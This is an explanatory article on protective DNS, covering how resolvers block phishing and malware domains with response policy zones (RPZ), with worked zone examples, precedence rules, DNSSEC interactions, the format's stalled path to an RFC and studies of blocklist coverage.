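# Blocking malicious domains at the DNS resolver: protective DNS and response policy zones

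## How a domain name is looked up, and who can stop it

The Domain Name System (DNS) is the distributed directory that translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses computers use to reach each other. Criminals depend on it too: phishing links use domain names, and infected machines often use one to find their command-and-control server, which sends the malware instructions. Protective DNS is a lookup service that withholds the answer, or deliberately gives a different one, when a name is on a list of threats. Many such services keep their blocking rules in a response policy zone (RPZ), a file in the DNS's own format that lookup servers can load, share and update automatically. The operator of a lookup server can block names without anyone else's consent, but the block protects only the people and machines that use that server.

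### One lookup, step by step

Suppose someone registered parcel-fee.example last week for a dollar or two (.example stands in for a real ending such as .com or .top). They put up a copy of a delivery company's payment page and texted the link to several thousand phones. Recipients have complained to the company that sold the name, but it has not replied.

When a recipient taps the link, the phone needs an address for parcel-fee.example, and gets it like this:

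1. The phone sends the question to a recursive resolver, the server that looks names up for users. Usually the internet provider or the employer runs it, and the phone receives its address on joining the network. A user can also pick a public resolver, one open to anyone, such as Google's 8.8.8.8, Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1 or Quad9's 9.9.9.9.
2. If the resolver has no recent answer in memory, it sends the question to a root server. The root holds no record of parcel-fee.example. It returns a list of the servers for everything ending in .example.
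3. Those servers belong to the registry, the organisation that operates a top-level domain. They return a referral to the authoritative server for parcel-fee.example.
4. The authoritative server holds the domain's official records and works for the domain's owner, in this case the phisher. It returns the address of the web server.
5. The resolver hands the address to the phone, which connects to the web server directly.

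Each record carries a time to live (TTL), the number of seconds a resolver may keep a copy. With a TTL of 3,600, the resolver can answer repeat queries from its cache for an hour without contacting another server. Caching makes the DNS fast but delays changes. Referrals in .com have a TTL of two days, so a resolver that looked up a .com name shortly before its suspension can keep finding it for a while afterwards. A rule on the resolver itself takes effect sooner because it applies to cached answers as well as new ones, so only the copy on the user's device has to expire.

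Traditional DNS lookups are unencrypted, so whoever runs the local network can read them and alter the replies. Encrypted DNS prevents this by sending the exchange between device and resolver over HTTPS, TLS or QUIC. The resolver can still filter exactly as before, because it has to read the question in order to answer it. With DNSSEC, the domain's owner adds digital signatures to the records, and a client that checks them can detect an altered answer, including one that a resolver altered to protect the user. The client still lacks the true address. RPZ's designers made some allowance for this. Vixie (2012) told an ICANN audience that RPZ does not interfere with signed data when the user's software is DNSSEC-aware.

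### Four parties who could act

The registrar is the company through which the phisher registered the name. It can set a status code called clientHold, which removes the name from the registry's zone, so the registry's servers stop giving out the referral. It can also delete the name or point it at a server under safe control. For generic top-level domains such as .com and .top, registrars work under contract with ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the domain name system. Since April 2024, that contract has required them to act promptly on good evidence of phishing, malware or botnet use, but it sets no deadline. ICANN's *Compliance With DNS Abuse Obligations in the Registrar Accreditation Agreement* gives the example of a registrar that suspends a five-day-old name with nothing on it but a fake bank login within two business days, but notes that this timeline is illustrative and not a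 requirement. These contracts don't cover country-code domains such as .de.

A registry can do the same thing with a code called serverHold, but its duty is lighter. It must at least refer the name, with the evidence, to the registrar. For parcel-fee.example, that means sending the complaint back to the company that is already ignoring it. ICANN considers registries better placed to handle threats that span many registrars, such as botnets whose malware generates names by algorithm. Some registries evidently do more than the minimum, since the DNS Research Federation (DNSRF) found that registries carried out 64% of the actions taken within 24 hours of a report.

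The hosting company rents out the web server. It can delete the fake page or close the account, and it is the only one of the four that can remove one page and leave the rest of the site up, which matters when criminals have broken into a legitimate site. ICANN gives the example of a car dealership's three-year-old domain with a phishing page on one franchisee's subdomain. Suspending the domain would also take down the corporate email and every other franchise's site. The domain parcel-fee.example has no legitimate content to preserve, and the phisher can rent another server and change one DNS record. Some hosting companies, known as bulletproof hosts, make a business of ignoring complaints.

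The resolver's operator can still block the name by adding it to a list. From then on, the phone gets either a reply that the name does not exist or the address of a warning page. APNIC's *Exploring the implementation and security implications of Protective DNS* (2024) points out that this takes no cooperation from registrars or the police.

| Who | What they can do | How fast | For whom it takes effect | What is left |
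|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registrar | Suspend, delete or redirect the name | A few days if responsive; weeks or never if not | Everyone, as cached copies expire | The web server, without its name |
| Registry | The same, or refer the case to the registrar | No fixed deadline | Everyone, as cached copies expire | The web server, without its name |
| Hosting company | Remove the page or close the account | No fixed deadline | Everyone, until the site moves | The name, ready for a new server |
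| Resolver operator | Refuse or replace the answer | As soon as the rule loads | Users of that resolver | The name and the site |

### Suspension and blocking

In May 2025, ICANN's Security and Stability Advisory Committee (SSAC) compared suspension and blocking in its report "DNS Blocking Revisited" (SAC127). Suspension removes the name from the DNS, so it stops working for everyone, while blocking changes the answers of particular resolvers. Presenting the report a year later, Aaron (2026), in *SAC127*, called blocking "a more limited alternative" to suspension and stressed that it does not take the content off the internet.

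A customer whose provider filters DNS lookups can't open the link to parcel-fee.example, but a neighbour whose provider doesn't filter them still sees the payment page. The site is still running, and the phisher is still collecting card numbers. The customer also loses the protection if they leave the house and their phone switches to a mobile network with an unfiltered resolver.

A mistaken block at a resolver does less harm than a mistaken suspension because it cuts a business off from one operator's users rather than from everyone. ICANN notes that registrars and registries can act only on the registered name as a whole, whereas a resolver can block the dealership's one infected subdomain and leave the others alone. A resolver cannot block a single page, because a lookup contains only the hostname and none of the web address after it. Removing a phishing page from a large shared site is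 therefore still up to the site's host. A block also affects every service that looks up the name, including email and malware traffic.

### How long a reported name survives

If the registrar acts quickly, a resolver block would matter for only a day or two. CircleID's *The Reporting Gap* gives industry estimates of 24 to 72 hours for a takedown when the registrar responds, and weeks when it does not. Measurements suggest that the slow cases raise the average considerably. In *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025) followed 690,502 phishing domains over 39 months and found that they stayed reachable for an average of 11.5 days after a blocklist had listed them. A few hours can be enough for a phishing site to collect passwords.

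The consultancy Interisle reports bleaker figures. Rose and Aaron (2026), in *Submission of Interisle research report*, counted 85 million names created in generic top-level domains in 2025, of which 8.5 million were on blocklists by May 2026. They then checked what had happened to the listed names in a few top-level domains. In .loan, 7.2% of 76,892 blocklisted names had left the zone before their first anniversary. By September 2025, the share removed was 16.3% in .pink and 9% in .gift. Rose and Aaron chose .loan and .pink for their odd growth, and one criminal network, FUNNULL, had registered most of the bad names there, so those two figures can't be treated as market averages. But they picked .gift at random from small domains with no history of abuse, and its removal rate was also low, though FUNNULL turned up there too.

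One batch of domains in .pink looks much like the running example. Someone registered 442 names beginning with "teleg" to phish users of the messaging service Telegram. Several months later, 34 of them were suspended.

Even after the United States sanctioned FUNNULL in May 2025, most of its .loan names stayed in the zone, and it kept buying more, some from American registrars. Resolver operators can block a domain without waiting for it to be removed from the zone. Rose and Aaron report that in the second half of 2024, Quad9 blocked more than 570 million queries to domains tied to another FUNNULL operation, an attack through Polyfill.io. A single browser can make many queries, so this count is a poor measure of how many people the block protected.

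Registrars cannot always confirm the abuse reported to them. Levy (2026), in *Namecheap phishing report data for 2025*, gave an ICANN working group figures showing that Namecheap and its sister company received 432,796 phishing reports in the year and could confirm phishing in 27% of them. Some of the gap may also come from definitions, because blocklists include many kinds of scam and fraud sites, and ICANN's definition of DNS abuse does not cover all of them. ICANN's enforcement is small in scale. It opened about 530 investigations between April 2024 and April 2026, according to CircleID, and about two thirds ended with a registrar or registry acting on the domain. The investigations directly dealt with some 25,000 names. Changes that registrars made afterwards reportedly cleaned up hundreds of thousands more, still far fewer than 8.5 million.

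Phishers seem to choose registrars more for low prices and convenience than for slow responses to complaints. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) used about 28,000 maliciously registered phishing domains to test which of 73 features of registrars and top-level domains were associated with more abuse. Each dollar off the fee was associated with 49% more malicious domains, free extras such as web hosting with 88% more, and automated registration or account creation through an API with 401% more. Strict registration rules were associated with 63% fewer. The speed of takedown made little difference, probably because phishing can be profitable even if the domain is soon taken down.

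To be sure that the names in their sample were malicious, Nosyk and colleagues kept only those that disappeared at the DNS level within a month. This limits the last result, because names whose registrars never acted would mostly have been excluded. The study therefore cannot show whether some abusers seek out such registrars. Abuse is concentrated, though. Rose and Aaron found that five registrars sold half of the blocklisted names created in 2025, and that at one registrar, NICENIC, 88% of the year's new names ended up on blocklists. Low prices or lax enforcement could explain this. The two often occur together, since a registrar with thin margins has little to spend on handling abuse reports and some reason not to turn away a bulk buyer.

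### Fast flux, and why a block on the name holds

A defender who cannot get the name suspended might try blocking the web server's address instead. Phishers use fast flux to defeat this. The phisher controls a large pool of hacked machines that relay traffic to the real server, and keeps changing which of their addresses the name points to. NSA's *Fast Flux* (2025), an advisory issued with five other American and allied agencies, describes names that change address every three to five minutes and use tens or hundreds of addresses a day. By the time a defender blocks one address, the name points to another. In a variant called double flux, the authoritative servers change as well. Bulletproof hosts sell fast flux as a feature. One advertised that only its relay machines would end up on the blocklists of Spamhaus, a large blocklist provider, and that customers' real servers would not.

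None of this helps the phisher against a resolver that blocks the name. The link in the text message still contains parcel-fee.example, so the phone still has to look up that name. The resolver checks the name against its list before considering any address, so changing the address makes no difference. To get around the block, the phisher has to send out a new name, and how long that works depends on how quickly blocklists add it.

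It is hard to measure how common fast flux is among phishers. Lim and colleagues found that 25.8% of the domains they tracked used TTLs under an hour, which fast flux requires. Many legitimate sites also use short TTLs, because content delivery networks (services that deliver a site from many locations) change addresses often too. The 25.8% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of tracked domains using fast flux with TTLs that short.

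### Where the technique came from

Blocking by reputation began with email. In the 1990s the engineer Paul Vixie created the first shared blocklist that mail servers could consult before accepting a message. He later brought the idea to the DNS at the Internet Systems Consortium (ISC), the nonprofit that maintains the resolver software BIND. Some resolver operators were already filtering by then, as Damas acknowledged in *Reputational DNS with an Introduction to DNS Response Policy Zones*, but each did it in its own way. Response policy zones (RPZ) gave them a common format. Vixie announced RPZ in July 2010 and made the case for it in a CircleID essay, *Taking Back the DNS* (2010). He wrote that ISC would publish the format and the code and leave others to decide which names were bad. Domain investors objected at once. One of them, Frank Schilling, asked in a comment on the essay who gets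 to decide what is malicious, and another commenter replied that the person relying on the names should choose whose advice to take. In *Response Policy Zones*, his slides for the second version, which shipped with BIND 9.8.0, Vixie wrote that "complaints are ineffective" and blamed the division of labour between registries and registrars.

Government and public services followed in 2017. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) introduced a filtering resolver for the public sector, and the Cabinet Office required central government departments to use it. NCSC's *Protective Domain Name Service (PDNS)*, first published that August, describes the resolver as running on an RPZ. Quad9 opened to the public in November. Packet Clearing House's *PCH/GCA Recursive DNS Project* traces Quad9 to its 2016 partnership with the Global Cyber Alliance, and says IBM joined the partnership a year later.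 The United States, Canada and the European Union have since started national or regional services.

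## Writing the block rules: how a response policy zone works

A rule in a response policy zone (RPZ) is an ordinary DNS record that the resolver reads in a special way. The left side of a record normally holds the domain name it describes. In an RPZ it holds the trigger, the condition that a lookup or its answer has to meet. The right side holds the action, which determines what the resolver sends back. This rule blocks the phishing site from the earlier example:

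```
parcel-fee.example    CNAME    .
```

A CNAME record normally makes one name an alias for another. In a response policy zone, a CNAME record that points to the root of the DNS, written as a single dot, makes the resolver reply that the name does not exist. The format's designers could give the record this new meaning because an alias for the root is valid but has no practical use. *DNS Response Policy Zones (RPZ)* (Vixie and Schryver, 2017), the format's specification, defines six actions and five triggers.

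### The six actions

| Action | Right side of the rule | What the client gets |
|---|---|---|
| No such domain (NXDOMAIN) | `CNAME .` | A reply that the name does not exist |
| No data (NODATA) | `CNAME *.` | A reply that the name exists but has no record of the requested type |
| Pass through | `CNAME rpz-passthru.` | The true answer |
| Drop | `CNAME rpz-drop.` | No reply |
| Force TCP | `CNAME rpz-tcp-only.` | A cut-off reply, after which the client has to ask again over TCP |
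| Substitute answer (local data) | Any other usable record, such as `A 192.0.2.10` | The record in the rule |

NXDOMAIN is the most common action, and it makes a browser give up at once. If the resolver drops the lookup instead, the client has to wait for a timeout. ZyTrax's reference *BIND9* puts that wait at five seconds or longer. The delay slows a misbehaving machine, but it looks like a network fault to a person.

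Forcing TCP defends against floods in which attackers send lookups with a victim's address forged as the source, so that the resolver's replies hit the victim. The attacker can't complete the TCP handshake from a forged address, while a legitimate client retries over TCP and gets its answer.

A substitute answer usually leads to a "walled garden", a web server that shows a warning page. If the rule contains only an address record, a mail server that looks up the domain's mail record gets NODATA. An alias avoids this because it applies to every record type. If the alias starts with a star, the resolver replaces the star with the blocked name. For example, `CNAME *.garden.isp.example.` sends a lookup of parcel-fee.example to parcel-fee.example.garden.isp.example, so the garden's logs show which blocked name each visitor wanted. For infected machines, that name can be enough to identify the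 malware.

### The five triggers

| Trigger | Left side of the rule | When it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Client address (Client IP) | `32.7.2.0.192.rpz-client-ip` | The device asking is 192.0.2.7 |
| Queried name (QNAME) | `parcel-fee.example` | The client looks up exactly this name |
| Address in the answer (Response IP) | `24.0.113.0.203.rpz-ip` | The true answer contains an address from 203.0.113.0 to 203.0.113.255 |
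| Name of the authoritative server (NSDNAME) | `ns1.bullet-dns.example.rpz-nsdname` | This server is responsible for the domain or one above it |
| Address of the authoritative server (NSIP) | `24.0.100.51.198.rpz-nsip` | A server responsible for the domain or one above it has an address from 198.51.100.0 to 198.51.100.255 |

Addresses are written in reverse order, as they are elsewhere in the DNS, and come after a prefix length, which is the number of leading bits that must match. A prefix length of 32 matches one IPv4 address, and 24 matches a block of 256. IPv6 works the same way, with "zz" in place of the double colon, so 2001:db8::3 becomes `128.3.zz.db8.2001`.

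This notation is easy to get wrong, and some published examples contain errors. NLnet Labs's manual for the resolver Unbound omits the prefix length in some sample rules. ZyTrax writes the block of 32 addresses containing 192.168.2.73 as `27.73.2.168.192`. The correct form is `27.64.2.168.192`, because Vixie and Schryver require every bit after the prefix to be zero.

Two other mistakes are common. One is ending the left side of a record with a dot, which stops the server software from appending the zone's own name, so the record falls outside the zone and does nothing. The other is expecting a name rule to cover subdomains. It covers only the exact name, and blocking the subdomains takes a second rule that starts with a star.

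### A small working zone

Suppose the internet provider isp.example wants to block the parcel scam and a few related threats. Its zone could look like this, with the rules numbered in the comments:

```
$TTL 300
$ORIGIN rpz.isp.example.
@   SOA   localhost. hostmaster.isp.example. ( 1 1h 15m 30d 2h )
    NS    localhost.

parcel-fee.example                  CNAME  warning.isp.example.  ; 1
*.parcel-fee.example                CNAME  warning.isp.example.  ; 2
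*.freepages.example                 CNAME  .                     ; 3
florist.freepages.example           CNAME  rpz-passthru.         ; 4
24.0.113.0.203.rpz-ip               CNAME  .                     ; 5
ns1.bullet-dns.example.rpz-nsdname  CNAME  warning.isp.example.  ; 6
```

Every DNS zone needs the SOA and NS lines at the top, which don't block anything. Rules 1 and 2 send visitors to the scam site to a warning page, whose address the provider publishes in its ordinary DNS. Rule 3 blocks all customer pages on a free hosting service that many phishers use, but not the service's own home page. Rule 4 exempts one legitimate florist. Rule 5 covers a range of IP addresses full of phishing sites. Rule 6 covers every domain that uses a particular authoritative server.

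In BIND, the provider turns the rules on with a few lines of configuration:

```
options {
    response-policy { zone "rpz.isp.example"; };
};
zone "rpz.isp.example" {
    type primary;
    file "rpz.isp.example.db";
    allow-query { localhost; };
};
```

Several rules can match the same lookup, but only one can change the reply. Vixie and Schryver compare the matching rules by a fixed series of tests, and the first test that separates two rules decides between them:

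1. If the name is an alias, a match on the original name beats a match on the name it points to.
2. A match in a zone that comes earlier in the resolver's configuration beats one in a later zone.
3. Between two name rules in one zone, an exact name beats a star, and a longer starred name beats a shorter one.
4. Between different triggers in one zone, the order is client address, queried name, address in the answer, authoritative server's name, authoritative server's address.
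5. Between two address rules of the same kind, the smaller block wins.

Resolvers break any remaining ties in an arbitrary but fixed order, so that they all make the same choice. A rule's action doesn't affect its priority, so a pass-through rule takes precedence only on the basis of its trigger, like any other rule.

When a phone looks up track.parcel-fee.example, rule 1 does not match, because the name is longer than the one in the rule, but rule 2 does. The resolver replies that the name is an alias for warning.isp.example and supplies that server's address. RPZ rules do not apply to substituted answers, so the warning page would load even if its server's address were in the block covered by rule 5. If the link uses HTTPS, though, the browser will probably show a certificate error first, since the provider has no certificate for the phisher's domain.

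The florist's page is at 203.0.113.20, so a lookup of florist.freepages.example matches rules 3, 4 and 5. Rule 4 beats rule 3 because it matches the exact name, and beats rule 5 because a queried name outranks an address in the answer. The customer gets the true address. The order of the lines in the file makes no difference.

The third lookup is for refund-desk.example, which the phisher registered this morning. No name rule covers it, but its web server's address, 203.0.113.80, matches rule 5, and its authoritative server, ns1.bullet-dns.example, matches rule 6. Rule 5 returns NXDOMAIN, which means the name does not exist, while rule 6 leads to the warning page. A rule that matches the address in the answer takes precedence over one that matches the authoritative server's name, so the phone gets NXDOMAIN. If the phisher moves the page to an address outside rule 5's address block, only rule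 6 matches and the visitor gets the warning page.

### Exceptions across several zones

Most operators use their own zone alongside feeds from security companies, and BIND accepts up to 64 zones at once. *Advanced Configurations*, a chapter of ISC's BIND manual, recommends keeping exceptions in a local zone listed before the feeds. A pass-through match there stops the resolver from applying any later zone, so a feed cannot block a name the operator has exempted.

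Listing the exceptions zone first doesn't always prevent a block. Suppose shop.example is an alias for shop.cdn.example, and the operator has exempted only shop.cdn.example. If a feed blocks shop.example, the resolver applies the block because it considers position in the alias chain before zone order. To prevent this, the operator has to exempt shop.example, the name users look up.

An exemption can also fail because of the resolver software. ISC suggests exempting business partners by their address ranges and authoritative servers, since an operator rarely knows all of a partner's domain names. This works if the resolver applies rules in the specified order. According to PowerDNS's *Response Policy Zones (RPZ)*, its resolver departs from that order for speed and privacy, checking the queried name against all the zones before it looks anything up. A feed's name rule can therefore take effect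 before the resolver has seen the partner's address, so the exemption is never applied. An operator who runs both kinds of resolver can get different answers from the same set of zones.

### Which trigger suits which evasion

Rules that match domain names work against fast flux, but not when attackers keep switching to new names. In an extreme case, the Conficker worm, which researchers first detected in 2008, could generate up to 50,000 command-and-control names a day. A list could in theory hold them all, but ISC considers it impractical to replace that many rules every day.

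An answer-address rule, by contrast, catches any name that leads to a listed address, even if the operator has never seen the name before. It works well against a gang that keeps its phishing sites in one rented block of addresses. It fails against fast flux, which scatters the addresses over many networks. It can also block many unrelated sites on shared servers, since ZyTrax points out that a single IP address may serve hundreds or thousands of them.

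Authoritative-server rules aim at something that criminals find harder to replace. In ISC's Conficker example, three rules take the place of the daily 50,000. Each one names an authoritative server that the worm's domains used, in this form:

```
ns.0xc0f1c3a5.com.rpz-nsdname   CNAME   *.walled-garden.example.com.
```

No legitimate domain used those servers, so ISC considered it safe to block everything on them. Malicious domains seldom have servers to themselves. An abusive host's servers may also carry innocent customers' domains, and a phisher who uses a large commercial DNS provider shares its servers with many legitimate businesses. Blocking that provider's servers would do far more damage than the phishing page.

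Whether a rule should match the server's name or its address depends on which one the criminals change. Double flux defeats an address rule because the address keeps changing, but a name rule still matches as long as the name stays the same. An address rule is better if one machine has many names, since a name rule would need to list all of them.

Phishers can also lie about their authoritative servers. The names of those servers appear in the registry's referral and again in the domain's own records, which the phisher controls. Vixie and Schryver report that many malicious domains publish nonsense in their own copy, such as a single dot. The referral is better evidence because it has to be accurate enough for people to reach the domain. But a resolver may have either copy in its cache, so the same rule can match at one time and miss at another.

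For this reason, ISC's *DNS Firewalls and Response Policy Zones* calls both authoritative-server triggers "unreliable". They can also be slow, because the resolver may have to look up the servers at every level of the name. ISC has seen delays of more than 60 seconds when some of those servers didn't respond. BIND can restrict the check to records already in its cache, but according to ZyTrax, the first lookup may then get through before the rule takes effect. The rule may therefore fail to block a phishing link that someone taps only once.

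An operator can use a client-address rule to cut off an infected machine, or to give a researcher's machine unfiltered answers while filtering everyone else's. These rules don't counter the phisher's evasions.

A reasonable approach is to start with name rules and add the broader triggers only for infrastructure that an analyst has checked. ZyTrax favours the authoritative-server triggers more, arguing that an operator who finds the servers behind one bad domain may stop the next one before it causes trouble. That is true, but someone has to research the servers first, and again when their customers change.

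### How the rules reach the resolver

An operator can edit a small zone by hand, but commercial zones can be huge. Vixie and Schryver mention one from 2016 with almost 8 million rules and 200 megabytes of data. Sending the whole file after each change would take too long. Because an RPZ is a DNS zone, servers can instead use incremental zone transfer (IXFR), the DNS's existing method of sending only the changes:

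1. The publisher adds or deletes rules and raises the serial number in the zone's SOA record.
2. The publisher's server sends each subscriber a short notification.
3. The subscriber's server sees that its own copy has a lower number and requests the changes since that version.
4. The publisher's server sends the added and deleted rules, and the subscriber's server updates its copy.

A publisher who regenerates the whole file for each update can have BIND compute the differences between versions. Vixie and Schryver write that this performs well even for zones of a million rules that change from minute to minute. Fast updates also matter when a rule is wrong, because subscribers keep blocking an innocent domain until the correction arrives.

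The resolver searches its own copy of the zone, so a user's lookup never waits for the feed's provider, and the provider does not learn which names people look up. ISC advises large organisations to have one internal server fetch the feed and pass it on to the other resolvers.

Standard zone transfers are unencrypted and easy to forge. A shared-key signature called TSIG lets the subscriber confirm that the rules came from the publisher and arrived unaltered. Publishers also have reason to restrict who can download the zone, because a phisher with a copy could check which of their own domains are listed.

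Authentication does not help if the provider is dishonest or has been hacked. PowerDNS warns that a malicious zone can block or change the answer for any name, so the operator has to trust the provider. Substituting answers is more dangerous than blocking them, because a rogue provider could send a bank's customers to its own server, though the browser's certificate check would still warn many of them.

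The operator can remove some of that power by overriding the feed's actions. Most RPZ software can replace every action in a feed with NXDOMAIN, so that the feed can make names appear not to exist but can't redirect anyone. The override also applies to the feed's pass-through rules, however, so exceptions that the provider wrote to protect innocent sites become blocks. It is worth checking the feed for exceptions before turning the override on. A local list of names that must always work, such as the domains of the operator and major banks, protects those names from both redirection and mistaken blocks.

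### When the blocked domain is signed

DNSSEC is designed to expose altered answers, so it conflicts with an RPZ, which alters them. Vixie and Schryver give DNSSEC priority by default. If the client requests signatures and the domain has them, the resolver ignores the rule and sends the true answer. A phisher who signs parcel-fee.example could therefore get past the filter on any device that requests signatures. Ordinary phones and computers usually leave the checking to the resolver, so the filter still works for them.

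BIND's setting `break-dnssec yes` closes this gap by making the resolver apply the rule and leave out the signatures. A client that checks signatures rejects the reply as a forgery, so the user does not reach the phishing page but sees an error instead of the warning page. Andrews (2022) explained in *BIND 9.18.2 break-dnssec question* that, despite its alarming name, the setting does not turn off DNSSEC checks in general. It affects only answers that a rule changes, that had signatures, and that the client requested with DNSSEC data.

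For a filter that only blocks, an error works about as well as NXDOMAIN, so the case for using the setting is strong. However, Andrews advised leaving it off on a resolver that handles lookups for another resolver closer to the users. If the outer resolver alters signed answers, the inner one may reject them and keep repeating the lookups. The inner resolver can then apply the rules to its own clients with the setting on or off.

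None of this lets a client verify that a block came from its chosen filter and not from an attacker. Some resolvers can attach an error code to report the block, but the code does not replace the missing signatures.

### Why a resolver may finish the real lookup first

In Vixie and Schryver's design, rules apply to answers, so the resolver completes the real lookup even after it recognises parcel-fee.example, and then replaces the result. Software may skip steps only if the outcome would be the same.

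One reason to look up the true answer before applying a name rule is that an answer-address rule in the first zone outranks a name rule in the second, and the resolver can't test the address rule without knowing the address. The lookup also keeps true answers in the cache, so when an operator withdraws a mistaken rule, the resolver can serve the correct address immediately.

Under the heading "Counterintelligence", Vixie and Schryver add that completing each lookup hides the block from the phisher, who runs the authoritative server for parcel-fee.example and can watch the queries come in. If a large provider's resolvers suddenly stop sending queries, the phisher can infer that the name is on a list and switch to a new one.

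But completing the lookup also sends the phisher information. If each text message contained a link with its own subdomain, the phisher could learn from the query which recipient had tapped it, even though the page never loaded. Malware can also put stolen data in the name it looks up, so that completing the lookup delivers the data to the attacker. PowerDNS cites this kind of contact with a malicious server as a reason to check name rules early.

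A rule may also have no effect if the real lookup fails, because there may be no answer to rewrite. ISC's Ondřej Surý gave this explanation in *Response Policy Zone returns servfail for time.in Trigger* (2023), after a user's rule for a broken domain produced only an error. Stirnimann (2016) had reported the same problem with a blocklist in *SERVFAIL takes precedence before RPZ policy action*. A dead phishing site does no harm, but the operator loses the warning page and the record of who tried to visit.

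With the setting `qname-wait-recurse no`, BIND does not wait for the real query's result when a rule can already decide the name. The default seems to depend on the version. ZyTrax says BIND waits by default, but Morris (2020), in *Response Policy Zone*, tested it and found that with no setting, BIND sent the real query without waiting for the result. With "yes" it waited, and with "no" it sent nothing. Stirnimann noted that the setting has no effect on name rules in a zone that follows one with answer-address or authoritative-server rules, because those could still change the outcome. An operator who wants early blocking should therefore put the name-only zones first.

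For phishing and malware, stopping early is probably the better choice. Finishing the lookup to hide the block is less useful than it appears, because a phisher can usually check whether a name is listed by querying a public filtering resolver such as Quad9. It also lets malware send out data in the lookup, and that data cannot be recovered. Finishing the lookup makes more sense for a researcher who is watching a criminal group and does not want to alert it.

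### An open specification that never became an RFC

Paul Vixie and Vernon Schryver designed RPZ in 2009, and Schryver wrote the first implementation. That implementation could only match queried names and answer that they did not exist. The syntax is untidy because the other triggers and actions came later. Vixie and Schryver acknowledge that they would have encoded the rules differently if they had foreseen them all, but by 2017 too many subscribers depended on the old forms.

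RPZ had been in use for years before its designers took it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards in a numbered series called RFCs. Vixie and Schryver dated their first draft 11 October 2016. In *New Version Notification for draft-vixie-dns-rpz-01.txt* (2016), Vixie said they wanted to document the existing format before considering new features.

The IETF's working group on DNS operations asked its members that December whether to adopt the draft. In March 2017 its co-chair Tim Wicinski reported in *DNSOP Call for Adoption draft-vixie-dns-rpz* that there was solid support, though he considered some of the objections significant. The group adopted the draft as an informational document, which would describe the practice without making it a standard, and planned to state the cautions clearly. One participant in the discussion wanted a companion document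 on filtering without withholding DNSSEC results, so that users could make their own decisions.

Then the chairs noticed that the draft's copyright terms allowed only the original authors to make modified versions, which the IETF does not permit for a working-group document. This mattered because some members supported adoption only if they could change the text. Woolf, the other co-chair, wrote in July 2017 that the authors had agreed to change the terms. But the draft expired that September with no new version, and Vixie and Schryver's next draft, dated June 2018, still barred modification.

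Vixie (2018) wrote in *independent reviewers needed for DNS RPZ RFC* that the working group had refused the document, so he was applying to the RFC series' independent submissions editor. The editor needed independent reviewers, and none of the three people Vixie had suggested had time. Paul Wouters, a critic of the draft, offered to review it and said that some people at the IETF were waiting for its publication so they could start on a successor that worked with DNSSEC. Vixie replied that he wanted to move on to improvements too.

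The working-group draft never became an RFC. It expired, and the IETF removed it from its document stream in July 2021. The available correspondence suggests that the effort stalled over who controlled the text and what cautions it should contain, though nobody seems to have doubted that the format worked.

BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS all support RPZ regardless, and Unbound has handled every trigger and action since version 1.14.0. ISC's *Response Policy Zones (RPZ)* calls the format an "open and vendor-neutral standard". It is open in that anyone can implement and use it without paying, but, as ZyTrax points out, changes to the specification remain up to its authors. Operators can write rules from the drafts, provided they check how their own software handles precedence and DNSSEC.

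## Choosing which domains to block

A resolver enforces the rules its operator loads, even if they are wrong. Before it can block parcel-fee.example, someone has to find the site, decide that it is malicious and publish the name, preferably while the text messages are still going out. Most operators subscribe to blocklists instead of doing this work themselves. These lists differ more than their similar descriptions suggest.

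### Where the lists come from

Many phishing entries begin with a user's report. Someone who recognises a fake payment page sends the link to their bank, or to a public collection such as PhishTank. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), whose members include banks, internet providers, police and security companies, pools phishing links from many sources. A report is good evidence because a person has seen the page, but it comes only after the phisher has started sending the link.

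Malware analysts run a captured program on an isolated machine and record which domains it contacts. Many command-and-control servers get onto blocklists this way. Governments and courts also supply names. In 2025 the FBI published more than 332,000 domains that it had found on the infrastructure of the criminal network FUNNULL. Commercial providers combine domains from these sources with their own evidence, such as links in spam, and sell the result as a feed. Some also score new domains automatically, before anyone has reported an attack.

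Rose and Aaron counted the names that appeared on eight widely used lists in 2025:

| List | What it covers | Names in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spamhaus DBL | Phishing, malware, botnets and other risky domains | 9,773,569 |
| SURBL | Phishing, malware and other abuse | 6,536,604 |
| APWG | Phishing | 207,812 |
| Invaluement | Risky domains found in spam | 183,107 |
| PhishTank | Phishing | 100,097 |
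| OpenPhish | Phishing | 95,412 |
| Malware Patrol | Malware and botnet control | 17,042 |
| URLhaus | Malware | 11,503 |

The counts add up to 16.9 million but cover only 14.9 million different names, so at least 86% of those names were on just one of the eight lists.

Much of the difference in size comes from scope. Spamhaus and SURBL also list fake shops, investment scams and other frauds. They often give no specific reason for a listing, because they handle too many names to classify each one and the industry has no standard categories for fraud. The NetBeacon Institute, which uses four narrower sources, counted 375,311 names for the same year, about a fortieth as many.

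A broad list is probably the better choice for an employer, since employees who need a blocked site can ask for an exception. An internet provider whose customers never asked for filtering has more reason to block only phishing, malware and botnet domains, since few people would dispute that aim.

Many phishing feeds contain full web addresses, but a resolver can block only the hostname. An operator who strips each address down to its registered domain could block an entire blogging platform because of one customer's page. Lim and colleagues dealt with this in their research by removing every domain that appeared in a ranking of the million most popular sites. Spamhaus separately labels legitimate domains that criminals have abused, so operators can treat them differently.

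### How little the lists agree

*Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (Plonka, Palacio and Perouli, 2025) reports a test of three free lists on real users' traffic. Earlier research had probed filtering services with artificial queries. Plonka works at WiscNet, a research and education network in Wisconsin, and the team wanted to know how protective DNS would perform on a network with hundreds of member institutions.

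The first list was the phishing and scam collection from LevelBlue's Open Threat Exchange (OTX). The second was the HaGeZi Threat Intelligence Feed, and the third was a malware list that Fabrice Prigent maintains at the Université Toulouse Capitole. All three are meant to block threats, not advertising or adult content. In the copies from mid-June 2025, HaGeZi and Prigent had 55,451 names in common, but only 665 were on all three lists.

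Plonka and his co-authors then captured the answers the network's resolvers sent from 19 to 25 June. The capture contained more than 890 million packets and 1.79 million different names. Of these names, 27 matched OTX, 2,907 matched HaGeZi and 236 matched Prigent's list. Three names were on both OTX and HaGeZi, 27 on both HaGeZi and Prigent's list, and none on both OTX and Prigent's. Together the lists would have blocked 3,140 names, about one in 570.

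A cautious operator who blocked only names that appear on at least two lists would have blocked 30 of the 3,140 names here. Some of the disagreement is deliberate, because the curators define "threat" differently. Plonka and colleagues found one frequently requested domain that one curator kept blocking while another made sure it stayed reachable.

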